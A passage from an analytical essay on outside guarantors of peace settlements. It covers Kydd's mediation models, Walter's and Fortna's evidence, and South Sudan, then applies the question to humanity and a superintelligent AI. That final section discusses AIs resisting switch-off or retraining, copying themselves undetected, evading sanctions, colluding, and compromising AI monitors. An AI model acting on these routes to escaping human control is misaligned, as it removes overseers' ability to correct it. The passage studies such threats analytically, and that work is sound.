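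Kydd also claims, more surprisingly, that a neutral mediator has the same problem. His example, scaled up to a prize of $100, shows why. Red holds $60 of the prize and Blue holds $40. If they fought, Red could expect to end up with $40 and Blue with $60, before subtracting the costs of war. War would cost Red $30 and Blue between $0 and $40, but only Blue knows the exact amount of its own cost. Blue prefers the present division to war if its cost is above $20. Below that, it will fight unless Red gives up enough. Red thinks the two cases are equally likely.

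Red could rule out war by giving up $20, but a smaller concession might be enough. Without advice, its best offer is to give up $15, which leaves a 12.5 percent risk of war.

Now suppose there is also a mediator, whose judgement of Blue is right 60 percent of the time. If Red trusts the mediator, it gives up only $10 when told that Blue probably won't fight, and about $18 when told that Blue probably will. The risk of war then depends on what the mediator believes and what it tells Red.

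| The mediator's belief | Risk of war if it tells Red that Blue won't fight | Risk of war if it tells Red that Blue will fight |
|---|---|---|
| Blue probably won't fight | 20% | 3% |
| Blue probably will fight | 30% | 5% |

War is less likely if the mediator says that Blue will fight, whatever the mediator believes. A mediator that wants only peace will therefore always say so. Red knows this, so it learns nothing from the warning and makes the same offer it would have made without a mediator.

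Suppose instead that the mediator also loses $30 in a war but values each dollar Red keeps as much as Red does. If the mediator thinks Blue won't fight, telling the truth raises Red's expected share by about $6.40 and the mediator's expected loss from war by $5, so it tells the truth. If it thinks Blue will fight, lying would raise Red's expected share by about $5.40 but the mediator's expected loss from war by $7.50, so it still tells the truth. Red can therefore believe the mediator when it urges a concession.

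The mediator can be honest without sharing Red's interests exactly, as long as it values each of Red's dollars at between about 78 cents and $1.38. At a lower value, it cares too much about peace to admit that Blue is bluffing, and at a higher value, it would encourage Red to hold out when Red would do better to give way.

Mediation does not make conflict less likely here, although Kydd concludes that it does. The mediator is equally likely to form either belief, so with honest reports the risk of war averages 12.5 percent, the same as with no mediator. Honest warnings prevent some wars, but honest reassurance causes others by leading Red to offer less. Red benefits mainly by conceding less to a Blue that would probably have backed down.

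Kydd's example of success comes from the Kosovo war of 1999. After more than two months of NATO bombing, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević. The Russians had told Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milošević believed the Russians because they shared his aims. But the visit may also have shown Milošević that Russia would not rescue him, and Kydd cites a rival account that casts doubt on both Russia's sympathy and the importance of the invasion threat.

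Suitable mediators are also hard to find, because they must favour the side they are advising and know a lot about the other side. Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but the same experience made him partial to them.

Bias may not be the only source of credibility. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model but argue that democratic governments have another reason to be honest, because their news media are more likely to expose deception.

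### Trust calls for a different mediator

Rivals who are about to disarm need to know whether the other side will keep its word. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) modelled this problem and found that bias in the third party usually hurts.

In this model each side can cooperate or cheat. Some parties would cooperate if they expected the other side to, while others would cheat anyway. The mediator has some evidence about each side, perhaps from that side's conduct in an earlier dispute, and tells each privately whether to trust the other. A side has reason to believe the mediator's reassurance only if the mediator would have warned it when the evidence was bad.

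Suppose a mediator between two parties, Red and Blue, would rather see Red cheat Blue than have no deal. It will vouch for Red whether or not Red plans to cheat, so Blue cannot believe what it says about Red. Red can still believe what it says about Blue. A mediator that wants only an agreement will vouch for both sides, so neither can believe it.

Kydd calls a mediator "exploitation averse" if it would rather have no deal than see either side cheat the other. Suppose the two sides are Red and Blue, and Red is 70 percent likely to cheat. A deal that both sides keep is worth 10 to the mediator, and no deal is worth 0. If the mediator does not mind Blue being cheated, it counts a betrayal as 0, so vouching for Red is worth 3 (30 percent of 10) and it vouches. If it counts a betrayal as −10, vouching is worth 3 − 7 = −4, so it warns Blue instead.

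Such a mediator cares about the outcome. In Kydd's account, it prefers a compromise to victory for either side but does not fear war so much that it would lie to prevent one. When George Mitchell began mediating in Northern Ireland, he told the parties that his only interest was to help them. If that were literally true, he would have had a reason to vouch for everyone, so the parties presumably trusted him for other reasons.

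Concern for reputation can make up for moderate bias. A mediator that wants to work again will hesitate to vouch for a party that might cheat. This helps explain why people in some Central American conflicts preferred local mediators with ties to one side over neutral foreigners. The locals would have to go on living with both sides. President Bill Clinton had less reason to worry about future work when he mediated between Israelis and Palestinians at Camp David in 2000, because he was unlikely to mediate anything as important again.

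### What happened when biased mediators took part

Studies of actual mediations need a measure of bias. In a 2008 article on information and bias, Burcu Savun distinguished a mediator's ties to one party from the difference between its ties to each. She argued that the difference matters more, since a state friendly with both sides may not favour either.

Kydd cites a study by Christopher Gelpi of international crises between 1918 and 1988 in which state leaders mediated. States that started a crisis did worse when they were allied with the mediator, which suggests that mediators won concessions from their allies. But many of the mediators were great powers, so they may have won these concessions through threats and rewards rather than trusted advice.

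Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, summarises his finding that mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at producing settlements in internal conflicts between 1989 and 2003. His explanation is that governments fear rebels will exploit the recognition and power a deal gives them, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator close to the government. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, reports that mediators biased towards rebels had no effect on whether the parties reached agreement.

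Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, examined 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that biased mediation was more likely than neutral mediation to produce power-sharing, outside security guarantees and provisions for justice. He argues that neutral mediators may hurry because they want to end the war, while biased ones take care to protect the side they favor. Mediators close to rebels tended to produce power-sharing in central government and outside guarantees, while those close to governments tended to produce regional power-sharing and amnesties for the government's side.

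These findings concern what the parties signed, and a security clause may achieve little if nobody enforces it. Svensson also counted a group of mediators as biased if any member was, so some of the success he credits to bias may be due to mixed teams. A mediator's past support for one side also does not always match the bias the parties perceive. When Norway mediated in Sri Lanka, it helped the Tamil Tigers build an organisation that could negotiate, and many Sinhalese concluded that Norway was on the Tigers' side.

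Mediators also do not enter conflicts at random. If a government's friends offer to mediate only when that government is ready to compromise, they will look more effective than they are. Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective and that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. His evidence on bias is qualitative, so it challenges Svensson's interpretation but does not overturn the statistical pattern.

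Menninga's study may explain part of the disagreement. Almost half of the civil war mediations between 1989 and 2005 involved several outsiders. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to produce an agreement, but only when the team was small. Balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way Menninga had expected. At least until the parties sign, a balanced team can reassure both sides, which a single biased mediator cannot do.

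### When the outsider has to use force

Katja Favretto (2009) argues in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?* that bias can help powerful mediators who may have to use force. Rivals may doubt that a power with little at stake will fight, but a power that strongly favours one side has an obvious reason to.

The argument holds for threats against the side the guarantor opposes, but a guarantor also has to restrain the side it favours. In the earlier example, upholding the settlement was worth 4 to the guarantor, whichever side broke it. Suppose the guarantor favours Red, and a Red takeover is worth 3 to it and a Blue takeover −3. It will then accept a loss of up to 7 to stop Blue but only 1 to stop Red. Its bias makes the guarantee stronger against Blue but nearly useless against Red.

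Richard Betts made a different case against neutrality in *The Delusion of Impartial Intervention* (1994). He argued that a war decides who will rule, so outsiders who want to stop it have to let someone win or impose a settlement themselves. In his view, a limited intervention can end a war by helping one side win, and an impartial one can if it is strong enough to force all sides to comply. He thought interventions that were both limited and impartial tended to prolong wars by keeping either side from winning, as he believed Western policy was doing in Bosnia. He did not object to impartial peacekeepers where the parties had already agreed to stop fighting.

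Betts's warning fits the second Beirut force, which had no settlement to enforce. It applies less well to a guarantor with agreed terms, which can punish whoever breaks them without choosing a winner. But if one party commits most of the breaches, a fair guarantor will mostly punish that party, which will call it biased. The guarantor may also struggle to find out who broke the ceasefire first.

### South Sudan loses one of its guarantors

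Civil war began in South Sudan in December 2013 between President Salva Kiir and his former deputy, Riek Machar. Uganda soon sent troops to help Kiir. A power-sharing deal signed in 2015 collapsed the following year. Sudan had earlier aided Machar's rebels, but in 2018 it joined Uganda in pushing the two men into another agreement under the regional bloc IGAD. Both countries became guarantors of that agreement.

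Kiir remained president under the agreement, and Machar became first vice-president when the new government took office in February 2020. Their movements and several smaller parties divided the ministries, seats in parliament and state governorships. The two sides were also supposed to merge their forces but never finished, and they repeatedly postponed elections.

The 2018 talks had roughly the balance that Menninga recommends, with a friend for each side, but it did not last. Sudan's army overthrew President Omar al-Bashir in 2019, and in April 2023 Sudan fell into its own civil war. After that it could not restrain Kiir, while Uganda still had a strong army and close ties to him.

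In early March 2025 the White Army, a militia drawn from Machar's Nuer community, overran an army base at Nasir in the north-east. The government blamed Machar's movement and arrested several of his allies. On 11 March Uganda's army chief, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, announced that Ugandan special forces were in Juba, the capital, and that Uganda would treat any move against Kiir as a declaration of war. Machar's party said the deployment violated both the agreement and a UN arms embargo. Later that month the government put Machar under house arrest.

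Uganda said it had sent troops at the government's request to prevent a wider war. The attack on Nasir was a serious breach of the ceasefire, and the Ugandan troops probably made an assault on Juba less likely. Kiir's government had also begun arresting Machar's allies before Uganda announced the deployment. But Uganda kept protecting Kiir after he detained Machar, with whom he was supposed to share power. Kiir could now break the agreement with less fear of an armed response, and Machar had no comparable protector.

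In September 2025 the government charged Machar with murder, treason and crimes against humanity over the Nasir attack. His party rejected the charges. Kiir suspended him from office. Some members of Machar's party stayed in the government under a rival leader, so the shared offices still existed, but Kiir had much more control over who held them.

That December, Kiir's government and the parties still working with it agreed to hold elections a year later without first completing the permanent constitution and census that the 2018 agreement required. Machar's supporters objected that they had not consented. In January 2026, government and opposition forces were fighting heavily in Jonglei state, and little remained of the bargain between Kiir and Machar.

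### Impartial about the parties, committed to the terms

"Neutral" can mean that a guarantor would punish a breach by either party, which makes its guarantee fair. It can also mean that the guarantor does not care whether the terms survive, in which case the guarantee is worthless. Kydd's trust-building mediator comes close to being neutral in only the first sense, since it wants a compromise to hold and objects to cheating by either side. Such a guarantor can also meet Walter's requirement of self-interest, provided its interest lies mainly in the settlement rather than in one of the parties.

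Few states fit this description, because they usually care about another country through their ties to someone in it. But a guarantor that favours one side can still be willing to stop either side if it values the settlement enough. In the example above, if Red's friend valued the settlement at 10 instead of 4, it would accept a loss of up to 7 to stop Red and up to 13 to stop Blue. The kin states in Northern Ireland came closer to this than those in Cyprus.

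A guarantor that rigidly enforces the terms of a settlement may protect one party's advantage, because the terms can be unfair from the start or become unfair as the country changes. The parties need an agreed way to revise the settlement, so that the guarantor can accept changes both have approved and resist changes that one side imposes.

Before signing, the weaker party should ask what the guarantor would do if its ally broke the agreement. In South Sudan, Uganda could have given a convincing answer only by making its protection of Kiir conditional on his keeping Machar in government.

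## What the cases and the statistics show about when guarantees hold

Of the eight guarantees described so far, power-sharing has clearly outlived only one, Syria's guarantee of the Taif Agreement.

| Case | Guarantor's interest | Strength and signal of resolve | Did it favour a side? | How the guarantee ended | Did power-sharing outlive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Lebanon, 1861–1915 | Keeping rival powers from gaining ground in the Ottoman Empire | Great powers; a French landing in 1860, then no troops | Several did, but different sides | War between the guarantors | No |
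| Cyprus, 1960–1974 | Ties of nationality for Greece and Turkey; bases for Britain | Troops on the island | Greece and Turkey did | Failed in 1963; coup and invasion in 1974 | No |
| South Vietnam, 1973–1975 | American credibility | Air power; secret letters | Yes, the South | Congress banned the use of force | It never began |
| Beirut, 1982–1984 | Weak, mainly credibility | About 5,800 troops in the second force, plus warships | Yes, in the end | Withdrawal after losses and the Lebanese army's collapse | There was no new settlement |
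| Sri Lanka, 1987–1990 | Strong: regional security and Tamil politics at home | At least 80,000 troops at the peak | Armed the Tamils, then fought the Tigers | The host government asked it to leave | No, apart from councils with little power |
| Lebanon under Syria, 1989–2005 | Strong: control of a neighbour | Tens of thousands of troops | Yes | Protests and foreign pressure | Yes, with breakdowns |
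| Northern Ireland, since 1998 | Strong: peace at home or on the border | British sovereignty; a joint treaty | Each has ties to one community | It continues | Not yet known |
| East Timor, 1999–2005 | Weak for most Security Council members | Up to 8,950 troops authorised | No consistent favourite | Peacekeepers left | There was no formal power-sharing |

Military strength does not explain which guarantees lasted. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Beirut, and India put a large army into Sri Lanka, but their guarantees still failed. How long a guarantor stayed seems to depend more on how much it had at stake. The United States soon left Beirut and the Security Council soon left East Timor, where they had little at stake, while Syria, Britain and Ireland had a great deal at stake and stayed. But a large stake did not always help the settlement. India lost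 nearly 1,200 soldiers without saving the provincial government it had promised the Tamils, and Turkey's interest in Cyprus led it to occupy more than a third of the island.

The two settlements with the longest peace, in Mount Lebanon and Northern Ireland, both had guarantors with ties to different communities who found it hard to act without one another. The guarantors of Cyprus's shorter peace also had ties to different communities, but each claimed a right to act alone, and Greece and Turkey often shared their clients' aims. Syria is an exception to the pattern, because it was a single partisan guarantor yet ended Lebanon's civil war and prevented its return for fifteen years. With so few cases, the pattern is a reason to prefer guarantors who restrain one another, but it doesn't prove that they work better.

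Peace and power-sharing also did not always go together. Syria kept the peace while largely choosing Lebanon's presidents, and Northern Ireland stayed at peace through long periods without a shared government. Most statistical studies measure only whether war resumed, so they can show that a guarantor prevented fighting but not that it protected each group's share of power. But they include wars without a guarantor, which a comparison of eight guarantees cannot.

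### Walter's 41 civil wars

Walter studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, of which 17 saw formal negotiations that both sides seemed to take seriously. She counted a settlement as successful if the two sides had really bargained over it, both survived as organised groups, and the war stopped for at least five years. Eight of the 17 cases passed this test, all six with an outside guarantee and two of the 11 without one.

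The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In Colombia small bands of peasants did most of the fighting, and in Yemen the royalists had to hire tribes for each operation. The rivals in both countries didn't have to merge partisan armies, so they avoided the dangerous period of disarmament that makes a guarantee necessary. Both cases therefore fit Walter's theory fairly well.

Her figures also suggest that the factors that lead to talks differ from those that end wars. Across all 41 wars, long and deadly ones were more likely to end in a settlement. Among the 17 with negotiations, length and death toll made no difference. A military stalemate still made a settlement more likely, and a guarantee had a larger effect. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others.

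The perfect record of guarantees depends partly on how Walter classifies the cases. Chad's factions signed an agreement in August 1979 after Guinea, Benin and Congo had promised a neutral force. The force did not arrive on time, and the new government broke down by March 1980. Walter records Chad as a war without a guarantee. Walter also excludes Nixon's promise to South Vietnam, because it was secret, but counts the 1976 agreement in Lebanon as a success, although fighting continued there.

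If Chad and South Vietnam are treated as failed guarantees and Lebanon in 1976 as a failure, the gap is much smaller.

| | Successful with a guarantee | Successful without one |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's coding | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 |
| With the three changes | 5 of 8 | 2 of 9 |

If guarantees made no difference and were distributed at random among the 17 wars, a gap as large as Walter's would appear about once in 440 tries, and one as large as the second gap about once in nine. Walter can fairly reply that her theory concerns guarantees the parties can see and believe. But her figures mainly cover guarantors that kept their promises, and rivals have to decide whether to disarm before they know whether their guarantor will.

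In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter extended the analysis to 72 civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992, and again found that guarantees made the parties more likely to carry out their agreement. In *Window for Peace* (2017), Dwyer points out that Walter's book counts a guarantee only if the outsider both promised and delivered it. This leaves unexplained why some guarantors break their promises. It also hides any effect of the promise itself, which may persuade parties to negotiate even if the troops never come.

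Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild (2001) studied only civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements and measured how long the peace lasted. They found that third-party involvement made peace last substantially longer. This supports Walter's argument, but they counted peacekeeping missions as third-party involvement, so their finding does not show that a guarantor must be ready to fight.

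### Peacekeepers and the length of peace

Walter concluded in 1997 that only peacekeeping backed by a promise to use force helps to end civil wars, and that unarmed observers would do little. Fortna tested peacekeeping more directly in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), following 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since the Second World War until the end of 1999. War resumed in 42 percent of the cases without peacekeepers and 39 percent of those with them, so at first sight peacekeeping made little difference.

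This comparison is misleading because peacekeepers do not go to countries at random. Fortna compares them to doctors, who see more sick people than healthy ones. Peace is usually more stable after one side has won, and UN peacekeepers rarely go to countries where that has happened. After 1989, UN and other peacekeepers deployed after 11 percent of wars that ended in victory but after more than 78 percent of those that ended in an informal truce.

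She therefore adjusted for how each war ended, how long it lasted, how many people died, how developed the country was and several other differences. After 1989, the risk of renewed war was almost 70 percent lower while peacekeepers were present. For example, a country with a 10 percent chance of returning to war each year has about a 41 percent chance of doing so within five years. If peacekeepers cut the yearly risk to 3 percent, the five-year chance falls to about 14 percent.

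The evidence that peacekeepers help is better than the evidence about which kind helps most. The results for different kinds of mission are also harder to square with Walter's 1997 conclusion. After 1989, small observer missions were associated with an 81 percent lower risk, and traditional peacekeepers, who carry light weapons and usually fire only in self-defence, with an 86 percent lower risk. Missions authorised to impose peace by force were associated with a reduction of just under half. This comparison may understate the effect of these missions, because all of them went to wars with at least three factions. Fortna also had only 55 cases after 1989 with which to compare four kinds of mission and account for many other influences. An earlier study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis had found strong benefits from missions with large civilian staffs but none from traditional peacekeeping.

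Fortna's coding also fits Lebanon poorly. Her data list it after 1991 as a place where UN peacekeepers were present and peace held, although Syria enforced the settlement. One doubtful entry would not overturn the overall result, but it can matter in a category of only seven or eight missions.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that many studies link peacekeepers to less violence, despite well-known problems with the data. They wanted researchers to study how, when and why peacekeeping works instead of whether it does.

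### How peacekeepers manage without much force

Few peacekeeping forces could stop a determined army. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Fortna argued that peacekeepers can still change the parties' choices by making an attack less worthwhile, reducing fear, preventing accidents and discouraging political abuses.

Peacekeepers make an attack riskier for the attacker even when they cannot defeat it. The attacker may have to kill foreign soldiers in front of witnesses, and can lose aid, trade or recognition as a result. In Zimbabwe in 1979, about 1,200 British and other Commonwealth troops were stationed in the areas where guerrillas assembled. The guerrilla leader Robert Mugabe called their presence "the really vital element", because it kept the Rhodesian army from attacking his men. The Rhodesian forces could have overwhelmed so few soldiers, but that would have meant attacking Britain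 as well as the guerrillas.

Third parties can also reduce the fear that leads a group to strike first. Suppose sharing power is worth 5 to Red, striking first is worth 3, and being caught by a surprise attack is worth 0. Red will wait only if it thinks the chance of a surprise attack is below 40 percent. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, it strikes, even though it would rather share. Observers who visit Blue's barracks and report that nothing is happening might lower Red's estimate to 30 percent, which would prevent a war without strengthening either side's defences.

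Accidents are dangerous because each side tends to read them as deliberate. A drunken soldier fires at a checkpoint, or a local commander ignores a ceasefire, and the other side retaliates before anyone checks what happened. Peacekeepers can investigate, carry messages between commanders and keep patrols apart. Dili had no peacekeepers left to do this in May 2006, when a warning shot set off the battle between the police and the army.

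A government can threaten a settlement without attacking anyone, by using its police to intimidate the opposition or by rigging the election that was supposed to replace the war. The losing side then has a reason to resume fighting. UN missions often monitor elections and train or supervise police to prevent this, but they need to be willing to confront the offender, and the UN mission in Cambodia rarely was.

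Dwyer distinguishes "transparency" guarantees, which monitor compliance, from "support" guarantees, which help with tasks such as running demobilisation camps. Neither can make an unwilling party comply. They suit rivals who want the settlement but fear each other, and are much less useful against a party that simply wants to win.

### Do guarantors choose the wars that would have ended anyway?

If outsiders offered guarantees only where peace was already likely, a guarantee could accompany success without causing it. Walter tested for this in two ways. She analysed the 17 wars with negotiations separately, so that the many wars without talks could not produce her result. She also read the histories of the talks, reasoning that if guarantees were unnecessary, rivals would have signed and carried out their agreements once they had settled the political issues.

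Guarantees often failed. Uganda's government and rebels agreed in December 1985 on a new army and a division of seats on the ruling military council. They asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for a force to monitor the ceasefire, but Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the agreement. In many other talks, rivals settled political and economic questions before security, the question they found hardest.

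This is good evidence that the parties wanted guarantees, but weaker evidence that a guarantee would have saved the Ugandan agreement. Britain and Canada may have stayed out because they expected the agreement to fail.

Dwyer studied how outsiders make this decision, using data on conflicts within states from 1989 to 2014, interviews with UN officials and a case study of the Congo. Guarantors were more likely to offer help where a war threatened their own economic or security interests. They gave stronger guarantees in ethnic wars, wars with many deaths and wars with several warring parties, where fear makes a settlement difficult. But they were also more likely to act if the parties had shown they wanted to settle, for example by signing a detailed agreement.

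These choices bias the statistics in opposite directions. Guarantees look less effective than they are when guarantors go to countries where many people have died and fear is high, and more effective when they go to countries whose leaders want peace. Fortna could adjust for deaths and for whether the parties had signed a treaty, but nobody can directly measure how much a leader wants peace. She found that consent-based missions were, if anything, less likely after a formal treaty, which suggests that they did not simply follow the most promising agreements. Diplomats may still have known things about the leaders that the data leave out.

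The Congo also shows that a guarantor can promise something it lacks the means to deliver. After several governments and rebel groups signed the Lusaka Accord in 1999, the Security Council waited more than six months and then authorised about 500 observers, with some 5,000 troops to protect them. Dwyer finds that the force was too small even to monitor the ceasefire, and that member states did not provide everything they had pledged. American officials could not expect Congress to pay for a larger force, but the Council feared that doing nothing would damage its reputation and stall the peace process, and its delay contributed to both. In 2013 the Council authorised a combat brigade to fight armed groups in the east.

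### Does the peace last after the enforcer leaves?

Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen argued in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that a ceasefire made under outside pressure is fragile. Each side learns from fighting what it could win, and an outsider who stops the war early may leave terms that one side thinks it could improve by force. If a settlement gives one side $50 of a $100 prize, but that side expects $60 from war after costs, it will keep the bargain only while the outsider can make war at least $10 worse for it. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires made under such pressure were more likely to collapse.

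They studied wars between states, whose armies stay intact after a ceasefire, so the result may not carry over to a country where rivals have merged their forces. Fortna's evidence from civil wars is more encouraging. When she counted the whole period of peace after a mission deployed, including the years after it left, peacekeeping since 1989 was associated with an 84 percent lower risk of war. Her tests also suggested that the effect declined over time, presumably as the missions departed. Peacekeepers therefore seem to provide some protection after they leave, but less than while they are there.

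Walter argues that an outsider should see rivals through disarmament, and the terms of the settlement should hold them together afterwards. Among the six settlements she counts as successes, those with few provisions tended to have large outside forces behind them. Lebanon's 1958 settlement provided for little more than a four-man coalition cabinet, and 14,000 American troops backed it. The only outside guarantee for Sudan's 1972 agreement was a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, that the southern rebels would be safe. But the agreement gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners.

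Sudan's peace survived the emperor's overthrow in 1974, so it did not depend on him from day to day. In 1983 Sudan's president dissolved the southern government, and the civil war resumed. Walter counts the settlement as a success because it lasted more than five years. But its collapse also shows a limit to her answer, since good terms can reduce the need for an enforcer only while the stronger side is willing to keep them.

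### Three wars that ended without a forceful guarantor

The civil wars in Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala ended between 1989 and 1996, and none had resumed by the end of Fortna's data. Mark Peceny and William Stanley's *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* (2001) uses these cases to challenge Walter. No outsider was prepared to fight whichever side broke the terms. They argue that outsiders helped mainly by encouraging both sides to accept elections, human rights and civilian control of the army. As the rivals adopted these practices, they had less reason to fear living under one government.

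Walter counts Nicaragua among the settlements that succeeded with an outside guarantee. The UN sent 260 unarmed peacekeepers, and Venezuela supplied 800 armed paratroopers. The agreement gave the Contra rebels 23 self-governing zones covering a fifth of the country and kept government troops at least 20 kilometres from the places where the rebels disarmed. The Sandinistas, who lost the 1990 election, kept command of the army. Walter can therefore argue that a modest guarantee was enough because each side kept enough protection of its own.

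That explains why Nicaragua needed few foreign troops, but it is hard to reconcile with her condition that a guarantor be strong enough to punish either side, since eight hundred paratroopers could not have punished the Sandinista army. Guatemala fits the 1997 version of her theory even less well, because the UN promised only to monitor the ceasefire and to support and verify the rebels' disarmament. Her later definition can include Guatemala because it counts offers to verify an agreement, but it gives up the claim that a guarantee must rest on force.

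Peceny and Stanley's explanation is hard to test because we can't easily tell whether former enemies had come to believe in elections or merely found them safer than more war. Either way, the rivals had less to gain from breaking the settlement, and the end of the Cold War had reduced the foreign support that kept both sides fighting. Monitors and a few soldiers could therefore reassure them. The same force would have done little in Sri Lanka, where the Tigers still wanted a separate state.

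## Whether any enforcer could stand above both humanity and a superintelligent AI

Most of the guarantors described so far came from outside the country whose settlement they promised to uphold. Humanity and a superintelligent AI would have no such outsider. A superintelligent AI is an AI system, or a population of systems, far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including strategy. Who could hold both sides to a bargain matters before anyone builds such an AI, because humans would have to arrange any guarantee while they were still strong enough to negotiate.

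Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so writers on the subject have no cases to compare, as political scientists do with dozens of civil wars. They rely instead on models, whose results hold only if their assumptions do, and on arguments from human history. The few relevant observations come from AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

### Why humans and AIs might not trust a bargain

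In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's account of war to AIs that have roughly human abilities, can plan strategically, and have goals that conflict with human ones. Like any two rivals, humans and AIs would both prefer some split of the resources to a war that destroyed part of them, but they might not trust each other to keep to the agreement.

Progress in AI could quickly change each side's chance of winning. Researchers have observed that AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, and that some abilities appear suddenly. Goldstein also forecasts that AIs may help to build better AIs, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Higher test scores do not necessarily mean greater military strength, but a large gain in strength would create the commitment problem.

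Humans might then do better to attack while they were still strong than to wait and face terms set by a much stronger AI. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities to keep the shift in power small enough for a deal. A cap would be hard to negotiate, because an agreement about how far an AI may improve itself also determines how strong it will be at the next negotiation. An off-switch would be hard to negotiate for the same reason, since an AI that accepts one becomes weaker.

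Goldstein sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans. He compares conflict with them to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. His model therefore applies to the years before superintelligence, when humans and AIs could still make a deal but would have reason to doubt that it would last.

### What a guarantor would have to do

At first the AI would need protection from humans, who could switch it off or retrain it despite any promise not to. Once the AI became much stronger, humans would need protection from it. A guarantor would have to be ready to punish humans early on and the AI later, and both sides would have to believe this from the start.

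Walter's three conditions are hard to meet together when the parties are humanity and a superintelligent AI. Human governments have an interest in protecting humans but much less interest in keeping promises to a machine. Anything strong enough to defeat a superintelligence would probably have to be one itself, or control something the superintelligence could not replace. An enforcer with that much power could also come to rule both sides, as Syria came to rule Lebanon.

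A guarantor would also find it difficult to show resolve. Walter's guarantors could station soldiers where an attacker would run into them. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians of their own, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. Destroying those data centres could kill the people the guarantor had promised to protect. Breaches might also be harder to recognise, because an AI that copies itself to another data centre may leave no sign as visible as an army crossing a border.

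### States acting together

States already have armies, courts and control over electricity grids. The powers that guaranteed Mount Lebanon showed that governments with competing interests can restrain one another for decades. Goldstein suggests that the international community could commit in advance to intervene if AIs revolted in a weak state, where a revolt would be most likely to succeed.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson models when such a threat would work. An AI that cares nothing for humans wants zinc that humans own. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 5 to the AI, while stealing it is worth 9 if unpunished and −3 if punished. The punishment might be a fine, a limit on its electricity or computing power, or the loss of internet access. If humans would lose 10 from the theft and 6 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the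 AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 12 from punishing it, they will let the theft go, so the AI steals.

This works only while governments can enforce the punishment. Thompson drops sanctions from his later models because a much stronger AI could evade or undo them. States would therefore be least able to enforce the bargain when humans most needed them to.

States would also be judging disputes in which they had a stake. They might punish an AI that broke its word, but the AI would have little reason to expect them to punish humanity. They would also sometimes disagree about the AI. A government that relied on an AI for its economy or its army might protect it from other governments, as patrons have often protected their clients. A coalition of states could deter a weaker AI for a time, but it would be defending one party to the bargain rather than holding both parties to it.

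### Rival AIs

Another superintelligence might have the strength states would lack. In Thompson's second model, several equally strong AIs each dominate an area and can take what they like from the humans there, but not from one another. Humans cannot punish their local AI, but they can move some of their production to a rival's area if the rival takes less.

The local AI can take everything now, or it can skim, taking little enough that humans stay. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and s what it gets in each period after humans have moved. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives the next period's income relative to this one's. It skims if δ(S − s) is at least S − T. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, it skims if δ is at least one half.

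The rival AIs in this model protect humans only by giving them somewhere else to go, not by enforcing anything. The protection is modest, because an AI always gains more by skimming than by trading honestly. Thompson acknowledges that it fails if humans cannot move, if the AIs collude, or if one becomes far stronger than the rest. Collusion is a serious worry, since many AIs might be copies of a single model. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to coordinate.

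Competition among AIs also helps humans only while they have something to offer. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) defines an AI's independence, θ, as the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. In his model, AIs competing for human partners will offer them at most 1 − θ of the resources, because that is all human help is worth. They will offer up to 0.4 if θ is 0.6, and nothing if θ is 1.

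Another hope is that AIs would protect human property to protect their own. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni discusses, argued in 2009 that the most important thing is a law all parties accept, under which humans could live on income from what they own. The writer Guive Assadi similarly argues for putting humans and AIs under the same system of property rights, because an AI that helped rob humans would weaken the rules protecting its own property. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, reply that AIs could respect one another's claims and still take from humans.

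The reply is strong if AIs can tell human owners from AI owners and trust one another to seize only human property. Syria disarmed most of Lebanon's militias but let Hezbollah keep its weapons, so a rule can have an exception and still hold for everyone else. The shared-property argument is more convincing for a period when humans and AIs own companies together and trade constantly, because seizing human property would then also disrupt many AIs' holdings.

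### When AIs police other AIs

Humans might instead use trustworthy AIs to catch untrustworthy ones. Mohseni models this with a population of AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants, whose goals include human welfare, leave humans a share of their resources. Misaligned variants leave nothing, so they multiply faster unless someone punishes them.

Let q be the chance that monitors detect a misaligned variant when all the monitors are aligned, and σ the fraction of its resources that the variant loses when detected. If its average loss, σq, is less than its gain from cheating, x, misaligned variants spread. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, the chance of detection falls to q(1 − z) when a share z of that population is misaligned. Monitoring then fails once z exceeds 1 − x/(σq).

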